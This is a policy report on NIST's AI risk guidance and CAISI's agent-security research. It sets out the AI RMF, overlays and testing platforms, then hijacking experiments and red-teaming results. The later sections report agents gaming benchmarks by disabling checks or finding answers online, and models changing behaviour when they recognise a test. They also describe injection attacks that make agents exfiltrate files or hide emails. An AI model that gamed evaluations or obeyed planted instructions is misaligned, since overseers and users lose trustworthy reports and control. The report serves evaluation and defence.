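Two parts of NIST produce most of this guidance. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) leads the AI RMF and the cybersecurity documents, which are mainly for organisations that deploy AI. CAISI writes for people who build or test advanced models, but the division is not strict. Stevie Bergman, CAISI's head of applied systems, said in May 2026 that organisations adopting AI need help working out which system suits their purpose, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). CAISI has a project on this in healthcare, finance and education, which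 ITL could just as easily have run.

### The four functions of the AI RMF

The framework describes the qualities of a trustworthy AI system and then what an organisation should do to achieve them. Such a system is valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable and protective of privacy, and its makers have dealt with harmful bias. These qualities can conflict. For example, keeping detailed logs of conversations makes a system more accountable but also creates a store of private information that someone could steal.

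The practical part has four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, each divided into categories and subcategories. Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three apply to a particular system at a particular stage. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory.

A benefits office, for example, might buy a model from a vendor and connect it to the office's rulebook so that a chat assistant on its website can answer questions such as whether a part-time job affects a housing payment. The framework does not prescribe forms, so the records in this example are ones such an office could reasonably keep.

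Under the *govern* function, the office decides who is responsible. Its director names an owner for the assistant, decides who may approve changes or shut it off, and requires the vendor to give notice before replacing the model. The office also adds the assistant to its inventory of AI systems. A year later, an auditor can find a written policy, an inventory entry and a named official to question.

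To *map* the risks, staff describe what the assistant is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. The assistant explains the rules but never decides a claim. Some claimants read little English, and others will type in details of their health. The worst likely mistake is telling an eligible person not to apply, because that person may never contact the office again and nobody would discover the error. If the assistant wrongly encourages someone to apply, a caseworker will at least see the claim. Staff record the purpose, users, legal duties and risks in a short statement. At this point the office might also decide not to go ahead with the assistant because a better search page would be enough.

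Next the staff *measure* the risks they have mapped. They might test the assistant on 500 past questions whose answers experienced caseworkers know. If it gets 30 wrong, its error rate is 6%. But if 100 of the questions were in Spanish, the rest were in English, and each language had 15 errors, the error rate is 15% in Spanish and less than 4% in English. Staff would also try to make the assistant reveal another claimant's data. The test report should include the questions, the scoring method, the results for each group and whatever the office could not measure.

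In the *manage* function, the office uses that report to decide what to do. It might launch the assistant in English, send Spanish speakers to a caseworker and test again after correcting the Spanish rulebook. It also decides how claimants can report a bad answer and which failures would make it switch the assistant off. The office produces a response plan and a signed decision with reasons for accepting the remaining risk. After launch, it also keeps a log of complaints and repairs. When the vendor changes the model, staff have to go back to mapping and measuring because the old results describe a product the office no longer uses.

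### The revision that the Action Plan ordered

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. More than 16 months later, NIST had not published a revised version. NIST states on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that a revision is under way, and lists it among upcoming work in its March 2026 slides. The 2023 text therefore remains current.

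The order does not change the framework's four functions. The clearest candidate for removal is a category under the govern function on the diversity of the staff who manage AI risks. NIST could keep the framework's subcategory on the environmental impact of AI if it removed only explicit mentions of climate change.

The future of the material on unequal outcomes is harder to predict. The instruction to revise the framework does not mention bias, and the benefits office has a practical reason to compare its Spanish and English results, since a product that fails one group of customers is faulty. A narrow edit would keep this material. If NIST reads the instruction broadly and cuts the material, an office that follows the new text might report the 6% average and never learn about the 15%.

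### Profiles and the AI 800 series

The AI RMF covers every kind of AI, so NIST publishes *profiles* that each apply it to a particular technology or sector. NIST also publishes separate guidance on testing and securing models. The table shows the stage each main document had reached.

| Document | Subject | Lead | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | Profile for generative AI | ITL | Final, July 2024 |
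| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | CAISI | Draft |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | CAISI | Draft, comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for evaluations | CAISI | Published by March 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after deployment | CAISI | Published by March 2026 |
| IR 8596 | Cybersecurity profile for AI | ITL | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| IR 8605 series | Security control overlays | ITL | Annotated outline, January 2026 |

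The **generative AI profile** covers systems that produce text, images or other content. It describes 12 risks that they create or make worse, and suggests actions for each, sorted by the AI RMF's functions. One of the risks is *confabulation*, in which a model states something false with confidence. The profile is a more useful starting point for the benefits office than the general framework, because the office's assistant might invent an eligibility rule. Biden requested the profile in his 2023 order, and it has outlasted that order. A profile for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, is at a much earlier stage. NIST released a concept note for it in April 2026.

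**AI 800-1** covers the deliberate misuse of AI models, for example to develop a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It recommends that developers predict such misuse before they build a model, protect the model from theft, measure the danger and hold back release until their safeguards are adequate. The first draft came out in July 2024. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 members, was among the commenters (SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024)). By October 2026, the companies it addresses had released several generations of models, and the document was still a draft.

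**AI 800-2** covers automated benchmarks, which CAISI uses to compare American and Chinese models. ExecutiveGov gives its title as "Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models". The guidance is meant to make results valid, transparent and reproducible. A result is valid if the test measures what the evaluator says it measures. A school mathematics test, for example, would be weak evidence of whether an assistant can apply housing rules. Another team can reproduce the result only if the report includes the model version, the prompts and the scoring method.

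AI 800-3 covers statistical models that help evaluators judge whether one system is better than another or only scored higher by chance. AI 800-4 covers monitoring after deployment, which matters because users ask things that testers didn't anticipate and a vendor's update can suddenly change how a system behaves. CAISI also planned guidelines on the security of AI agents.

These documents complement each other reasonably well. The AI RMF recommends that the benefits office measure risk, AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 help it do so properly, and AI 800-4 covers what happens after launch. But CAISI wrote the testing guidance for evaluators with technical training, so a small office would probably have to hire someone to use it or rely on its vendor's tests.

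### The cybersecurity profile

The Cyber AI Profile starts from a different NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework, which many security teams already use to organise their work. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) goes through the outcomes in that framework and adds what AI changes about each. It has three areas of focus:

- "Secure" is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers.
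- "Defend" covers the use of AI to detect and respond to attacks.
- "Thwart" is about resisting attackers who use AI themselves.

The last area applies even to organisations that have no AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of *spear-phishing*, a fraudulent message written for one victim. AI makes these messages more convincing and can add a fake voice or video, so employers have to update their staff training.

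More than 6,500 people joined the community that contributed to the profile, according to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025). NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 with a 45-day comment period, and planned to release a fuller "initial public draft" in 2026. That draft does not appear among the cybersecurity publications NIST lists from 19 August to 19 November. NIST had a month left to meet its plan.

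### What a control overlay is

The AI RMF advises organisations to manage their security risks but doesn't specify which settings a security engineer needs to change. NIST's *control overlays* for AI are meant to provide that detail.

They build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A *control* is a single safeguard, such as keeping logs or scanning for software flaws. A *baseline* is a preselected set of controls, and NIST has different ones for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. An *overlay* adapts that set to a particular technology or setting. It can add controls, specify details the catalogue leaves open (such as how often to scan), change the wording or explain how a control applies.

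In a January outline, NIST (2026) describes how its staff build an overlay. They match each attack in NIST's taxonomy with controls that would prevent or limit it, and identify which of those controls an organisation that uses the moderate baseline should already have. Then they tailor the controls to specific uses of AI. The first overlay covers *predictive AI*, which forecasts or classifies. The overlay's two examples are a system that predicts when machines will need repair and one that screens job applications.

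Control AC-06, "least privilege", is one example. In any computer system, it means that people and programs get only the access they need for their work. The overlay explains that for predictive AI this includes the model itself and the *pipelines*, the automated processes that feed it data or retrain it. In the hiring example, an employer could let the model read applications and write scores, but not open payroll records. Recruiters could see the scores without being able to change the training data. An attacker who took over a recruiter's account could not then easily train the model to favour certain candidates.

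The wording of the requirement stays the same. The outline summarises 11 sample controls, and for ten of them NIST proposes only to add explanation. For the other, on scanning for vulnerabilities, it would also fill in one of the blanks. An overlay is therefore mostly a guide to applying existing controls to AI systems. This makes it convenient for federal agencies and their contractors, many of which already work with SP 800-53. It is less useful to a small business, because NIST assumes that the reader has a working security programme.

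NIST plans five volumes, starting with an overview and the predictive AI overlay, followed by volumes on generative AI, AI developers and agents. It first aimed to publish a draft overlay in late 2025, early in fiscal 2026. The January outline moved the date to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. By 20 October NIST had renamed the project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but the outline was still the latest document on it. NIST intends to finish all the volumes in 2027 "pending available resources", a condition that looks important after two missed dates.

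### The AI Technology Evaluation platform

In July 2026, ITL launched a testing service called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on test data that it keeps hidden on its own system so that developers cannot train their models on the questions.

Anyone who accepts the rules can take part, as a data provider or a model provider, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. A data provider supplies an original dataset that others cannot access and a useful task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models perform that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same questions. NIST protects what participants submit as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not secret.

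The first three tests all ask a model to interpret images:

| Test | Number of trials | How NIST scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking differences between human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The scoring methods suit the tasks. *Mean squared error* averages the squared differences between the answers and the correct values, so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones. A *detection cost function* sets separate penalties for missed events and false alarms, which makes sense for emergency services, where missing a fire is usually worse than responding to a false alarm.

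NIST publishes each model's name and scores with a measure of uncertainty, so a company cannot submit a model and keep a poor result private. This contrasts with the pause on CAISI's reports, which cover much more sensitive subjects. AITE does not test for dangerous capabilities, and none of its first tasks involves a conversation with a user.

The platform is also still very small. NIST (2026) launched it with results from a single model and will accept only a "very limited number" of additional tests and models in the first of four phases. NIST hopes to eventually reach hundreds of tasks. It tests models in the order they arrive, but in the early phases it chooses data providers based on how useful their tests would be and how easy they would be to add. A benefits office with thousands of old claimant questions could offer them as a dataset, but it might wait a long time for them to be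 added.

Buyers should be careful with the scores. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's performance on these tasks may not carry over to others. A model that reads genome images well could still give bad advice about housing payments. The *FAQs* also warn that a result is not an endorsement.

### Whether the guidance is too general

Critics of the AI RMF object that nobody can check compliance with it. Suppose one benefits office accepts an error rate of 6% and another refuses to launch a system with a rate above 1%. Both can show an auditor a policy, a risk statement, a test report and a signed decision, and both can say they followed the framework. The auditor can confirm that the records exist and make sense, but can't fault the first office's error rate because the framework sets no maximum. A company can also adopt the framework's vocabulary and change little else.

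NIST describes the AI RMF as voluntary and independent of any sector or use, so that organisations of every size can adapt it. It never meant the framework to be a pass-or-fail test, and there is a good argument for this choice. A single limit on error rates would be wrong for most organisations, because a 6% error rate might be acceptable in a tool that suggests search terms but disastrous in one that calculates drug doses. A limit based on the chatbots of January 2023 would also be far too lenient for today's models.

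Another reason is that in many areas nobody yet knows how to write a precise rule. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's policy work on AI standards, said in May 2026 that the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate older predictive systems, which most organisations still use. Detailed requirements based on weak measurements would give a false sense of safety and might force companies to pay for the wrong tests.

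Regulators with a narrower field can be more specific than NIST. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has written a framework for its examiners that covers uses of AI such as credit decisions and fraud detection. It sorts systems into risk tiers and gives examples of controls (OCC (2026)). These controls are also "illustrative", but an examiner who knows the bank and its business can ask why one is missing, whereas NIST has no examiners and does not know who its readers are.

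The AI RMF is therefore too general to enforce, as the objection says, though NIST is right that a general framework should not be designed for enforcement. NIST's answer works only if more specific documents supply the missing detail, and those are late. The overlays would give an auditor something concrete to check, such as whether a hiring model can open payroll records, but organisations cannot use them while they exist only in outline. Until they are ready, laws and contracts that refer to the AI RMF have to rely on its general wording.

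There is little evidence of how widely organisations have adopted the framework. The guidance is voluntary, so users have no duty to report to NIST. NIST collects examples of organisations that use the framework, and more than 1,700 people registered for its webinar on AI standards in March 2026. These examples and registrations show interest, and perhaps a wish to influence the text, but they don't show how many organisations have changed how they work.

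Counting the organisations that use the guidance would show little, because NIST invites readers of the Playbook and the overlays to use "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like. The count could include both an organisation that rebuilt its approval process and one that only copied a page of definitions. It would be more useful to know whether organisations that follow the guidance closely have fewer or less serious failures than similar ones that do not. Researchers would need reliable incident records from both groups to find out, and NIST's workshop report lists the sharing of incident information as work still to be done.

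## What the center's experiments show about the security of AI agents

CAISI's main reports rate Chinese models, but its published work on AI agents deals mostly with American ones. That work examines how an outsider can take over an agent while it is working for someone else, and how an agent can score well on a test without having the skill the test should measure.

### Why agents are hard to secure

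In *agent hijacking*, or indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in data that an AI agent will read. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the worker's request and the text of every email into one input. If an email from a stranger contains an instruction, the model may carry it out, because nothing in the input reliably separates commands from material that the model should only read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model directly.

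CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking as a new form of an old security problem. Databases had a similar weakness, where they could run commands that a visitor typed into a search box. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data separately. That fix is not available inside today's language models, which generally read both as a single stream of text.

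The damage planted instructions can do depends on what the agent has permission to do. A chatbot that follows them gives a bad answer, which the user may notice, but an agent with access to a mailbox, a payment system or a company's code can use that access for the attacker. An organisation can reduce the risk by choosing a model that is better at ignoring planted instructions or by giving the agent fewer permissions. CAISI's experiments mostly measure how well models ignore these instructions.

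### The hijacking tests of January 2025

CAISI published its first hijacking results on 17 January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The staff used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent does an ordinary task for its user and reads data in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The staff tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which had been among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

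The staff spent several days repairing bugs in the framework and adding more serious goals for the attacker. In the new tests, they tried to hijack the agent and make it run a program from an untrusted address, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a suspicious link to everyone the user was about to meet. They frequently succeeded at each.

They then *red-teamed* the model, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Together with the UK AI Security Institute, they developed attacks for this particular model on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on other tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking simulations, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system the agent works in.

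A customer who saw only the 11% result could have concluded that the model was fairly safe. The model was the same in both results. A fixed set of attacks mainly tests whether a developer has dealt with those attacks, but real attackers can write new ones. CAISI concluded that evaluations have to adapt to each new model, and NIST's March 2026 slides list tests with novel attacks among the center's regular work. This is a lot of work for a small office, because skilled people have to repeat much of it whenever a developer releases a model.

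The 81% figure is now mainly of historical interest because it describes one old model in a simulated workplace, and later models resist such attacks much better.

CAISI also compared what an attacker would gain from five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely by task. The attack on the large files rarely worked but would do great harm when it did. Running a malicious program was likely to succeed and also dangerous, since it could enable other attacks.

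With five equally weighted tasks, a developer who blocked only the harmless email could lower the average by up to 20 percentage points without making users much safer. A buyer needs the attack success rate for each kind of harm, starting with the harms that the agent's permissions make possible.

### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

AgentDojo tries each attack once, but a model can respond differently when it gets the same input again, and an attacker can often retry for almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

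1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who makes about 700 attempts can raise it to 50%.

CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula predicts almost exactly 100%, which is too high because some of the five tasks were harder for the attacker than others. If repeated attacks eventually succeeded on four tasks but never on the fifth, the average would never exceed 80%. Putting an average rate into the formula overestimates the risk whenever the underlying rates differ.

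Attackers who learn from their failures push the result the other way. They can see what an agent refused and change the next message, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. The formula doesn't account for this, or for defenders who also learn, such as an email provider that might block a sender after a few suspicious messages.

A large set of attacks may also contain few different ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from the University of Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang University in China and KTH in Sweden attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained it on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 difficult tasks. At worst, the model trained on the larger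 collection was hijacked in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model.

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the study's four comparisons, although forty tasks is a small sample. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to repetition, since both tools tended to reword a trick that had already worked. A vendor's statement that its agent has survived thousands of attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many distinct techniques those attacks used.

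### The competition with Gray Swan

Gray Swan, an AI security company, later ran a public competition in which people attacked 13 frontier models. The UK institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI helped with the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants, who shared a $40,000 prize pool, made about 272,000 attempts. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model.

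The 41 scenarios covered agents that use business software, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They could put text in one place that an outsider might plausibly control, such as an email or a web page. To win, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and not mention it in its final message to the user. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read, omits it from the summary and otherwise gives a normal answer. The user could miss the deadline without suspecting an attack.

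The success rate of hijacking attacks ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using business software (4.8%), followed by agents operating a computer (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

General ability was a poor predictor of security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak (−0.31) and could easily have been due to chance. Within the Claude family, though, the more capable models resisted attacks better. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends that organisations make such comparisons when choosing a model for an agent.

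The results for Opus 4.5 are another example of attempts that are not independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it across the 37 scenarios in the final count, or roughly 324 per scenario. Twenty-four scenarios remained unbroken, but only about seven would have if every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their effort evenly. Uneven effort explains some of the gap, but the model's weaknesses were probably also concentrated in certain situations. An organisation that used Opus 4.5 in one of the 13 scenarios that participants broke would have faced a higher risk than the average suggests.

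#### Whether attacks transferred

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The attacks transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, which any one company would find hard to fix by filtering out a particular phrase. The total of 8,648 successes overstates the variety of the attacks, because the organisers removed exact duplicates but not rewordings such as these.

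This makes attacks that beat a strong model more valuable to an evaluator than a much larger collection of attacks that beat a weak one. Attacks that beat a strong model are also more dangerous to publish. Gray Swan publicly released 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on no closed model. It gave each participating developer the attacks on its own products and shared the full set with CAISI and the UK institute.

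#### How far the rates apply outside the competition

Participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks in a single turn. The competition did not test attackers who build up to a request over several exchanges. Most models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. When attacks were rerun on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off, so the rates may be somewhat high for products that use reasoning.

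The organisers designed the scenarios with companies whose models they tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. That is a conflict of interest, although helping with the design did not guarantee a good result. Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, for example, had one of the worst results, with 51% of the rerun attacks succeeding against it.

Even the best rate in the competition would be a problem for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day. Dziemian and colleagues therefore argue that training the model is not enough. They recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. The email agent could, for instance, read and summarise messages on its own but need the worker's approval to send one. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for evidence on agent security (Federal Register, 2026).

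### Results for newer models

The models in the competition are now about a year old, and newer figures come mainly from developers' *system cards*, the safety documents they publish with a model. Anthropic provides the most detail. Its results now include a test it developed with Gray Swan, the UK institute and CAISI, according to the news site TechFeed. The test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older one that had become too easy for Claude models.

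On this test, 0.2% of attacks against Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, succeeded at the first attempt, and 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the same test.

The table compares several results with what the formula predicts. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so the rows do not measure progress from one model to the next.

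| Model and test | First attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer test | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
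| Claude Opus 5, newer test | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula always gives too high a figure, especially after many attempts. Multiple attempts still raise the risk a lot (tenfold for Opus 5, for example), which a single-attempt score doesn't show.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on the kind of work it does. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempted attacks in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through its screen, attackers got through within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with Anthropic's extra safeguards on.

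The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 tests of Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent. This is a very good result, but 129 tests cannot rule out a small risk. If attacks actually succeeded 2.3% of the time, all 129 would still fail about one time in 20. The tests also do not include attacks that nobody has invented yet, and new attacks mattered a great deal in January 2025.

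Comparing companies is harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers addressed it directly but did worse when the attack arrived through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, without results for repeated attempts, and that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A public federal test under identical conditions would help buyers compare the latest agents. CAISI has the attacks and the experience to run one but would need permission to publish the results.

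### Agents that cheat on tests

CAISI's other main finding about agents concerns the tests themselves. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published by Hamin and Edelman in December 2025, describes how CAISI searched its old records for cheating. Under its definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the evaluator wanted to measure and what the test checks, even if it breaks no stated rule and does not intend to deceive.

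Hamin and Edelman distinguish *solution contamination*, in which a model finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked, from *grader gaming*, in which the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. They found both in benchmarks that CAISI uses to compare models.

| Benchmark | What the model should do | What some models did instead | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve a hacking puzzle | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
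| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix a reported bug | Looked up newer code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix a reported bug | Disabled a check so that the code passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version | Exploit a particular software flaw | Crashed the server by another method | 4.8% |

These figures are minimums because they include only successful cheating that the search detected. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI reports that every model in its Cybench records tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle. Some did so in most of their runs, but none of the guesses was right.

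There were too many records for people to read, so three language models reviewed each *transcript*, the full record of an agent's messages and actions, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each model had a list of known tricks, examples and the intended solution, and rated its confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case if the average rating was at least 5, and people then checked every case of successful cheating in the published results. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that in early 2026 the center contributed what it had learned to a joint paper with the UK institute and other evaluators.

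#### What cheating does to a score

A rate of 0.3% hardly changes a benchmark average. CVE-Bench is more worrying because the version CAISI examined had only 15 tasks, each worth almost seven percentage points. Several models found shortcuts in the same tasks, and a model that passed three tasks this way would gain 20 points, more than the 14-point lead Kimi K2 Thinking had over DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench in CAISI's evaluation. There is no evidence that Kimi got its lead by cheating, but a reader would need to know how CAISI checked the runs before relying on a gap of that size.

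Cheating can also make comparisons unfair, since a model that follows the evaluator's intentions gets a lower score than an equally skilled model that cheats. Other evaluators have seen larger effects than CAISI did. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* cites work by Scale AI, which found that models' scores fell by about 15% when they could no longer reach a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests, so a pass was a sign of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

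CAISI has since changed its tests. Coding agents now work entirely offline, and agents in cyber tests can install software and visit only approved websites, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The instructions for CVE-Bench now state that crashing the server by any method other than the specified flaw counts as failure. The old instructions did not require the model to use that flaw, and a vague ban on looking up information could have discouraged legitimate research.

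Human security researchers use the internet, so an agent cut off from it by these restrictions may score lower than it would in a real attack. But an open connection can harm outsiders as well as make the score less reliable. In August 2026, the UK institute disclosed that agents in its cyber tests had acted against real targets (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

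Closing loopholes does not help if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) highlights a figure in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic's reviewing system judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

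The audit did not measure hijacking, but the same problem could affect hijacking tests. A model that recognises a simulated office might treat suspicious emails with more care than it would in a real one, so the test would overstate how well it resists attacks. Evaluators could check for this by running the same attacks in a copy of a real workplace and comparing the attacks' success rates.

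## Standards and identity for AI agents

Better models make it harder to hijack an agent, and tighter permissions limit the damage when someone succeeds. But permissions only work if other systems can recognise the agent, and many cannot distinguish it from the employee whose password it is using. NIST is working on this through the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI launched on 17 February 2026. By early December the initiative had produced useful summaries and advice, but apparently no finished standard or guideline specifically for agents.

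### The three parts of the initiative

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives a mainly commercial reason for the programme. Agents can work on their own for hours, writing code, managing email and shopping, but they are much less useful if they cannot connect reliably to other systems. CAISI runs the initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. Its stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

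One part of the initiative supports industry-written standards. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for standards bodies to build on. So far it has mostly gathered opinions, through a request for information and a series of listening sessions, and has not yet published the guidelines.

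This part is also meant to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies, though that leadership is hard to measure. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes AI work at two organisations that develop many web and internet standards, and names six others working on different parts of the subject. Flanagan found less duplication between W3C and IETF than one might expect. Engineers from many countries and companies negotiate the text of standards in such bodies, so a government gains influence mainly by sending capable people to meetings for years, which is difficult for an office as small as CAISI.

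The initiative's work on open-source protocols has the fewest visible results. NIST is supposed to find and reduce barriers that keep agents from working together, while the National Science Foundation invests in open-source projects and their security. The launch documents name no particular protocol, budget or deadline, so it is impossible to say whether this work is late. Companies had built the main protocols before the initiative began.

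Research on agent security and identity has produced the most results. It includes CAISI's hijacking work and an identity project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds example security systems with industry. NIST also promised security evaluations to help consumers compare agents. These can help consumers only if they are published, but in June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models.

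### The request for information on agent security

CAISI started collecting evidence before the launch. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared on 8 January, with comments due by 9 March. It covered agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software, for example by sending a payment. It left out ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

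CAISI was interested in three sources of risk: attackers who feed a model malicious data, hidden backdoors in the model, and models that cause harm although nobody has tampered with them. Its questions came in five groups:

- which threats are unique to agents, and how they are changing
- which safeguards work, whether in the model, in the software around it or through human approval
- how to assess a particular agent and detect incidents once it is in use
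- how to restrict and monitor the places where an agent acts, and how to undo its actions
- what research, government help or foreign experience would be useful

CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with little time. The question about the special risks of several agents working together was not one of them, so the responses may cover that subject less fully.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counts more than 80 substantive comments from AI developers, cloud and security companies, trade associations, universities and non-profits. For example, Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* on behalf of an association of more than 270 computing research organisations.

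CAISI published its own analysis in May. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

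#### Where respondents agreed

According to the Technology Policy Institute, the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and others preferred new overlays or profiles for agents over a separate set of rules. This approach would save money for companies that already base their security on NIST's documents, but it also makes technical sense because an agent is still software with accounts and permissions.

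Many respondents also rejected the idea that a well-trained model is enough protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, noted in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that the models inside agents are often non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different results. Along with security firms such as CrowdStrike, it wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. For example, a payment system can reject every transfer above $500, however cleverly an attacker words the instructions. The Forum's position is significant because the developers' own association is in effect admitting that their models cannot guarantee security.

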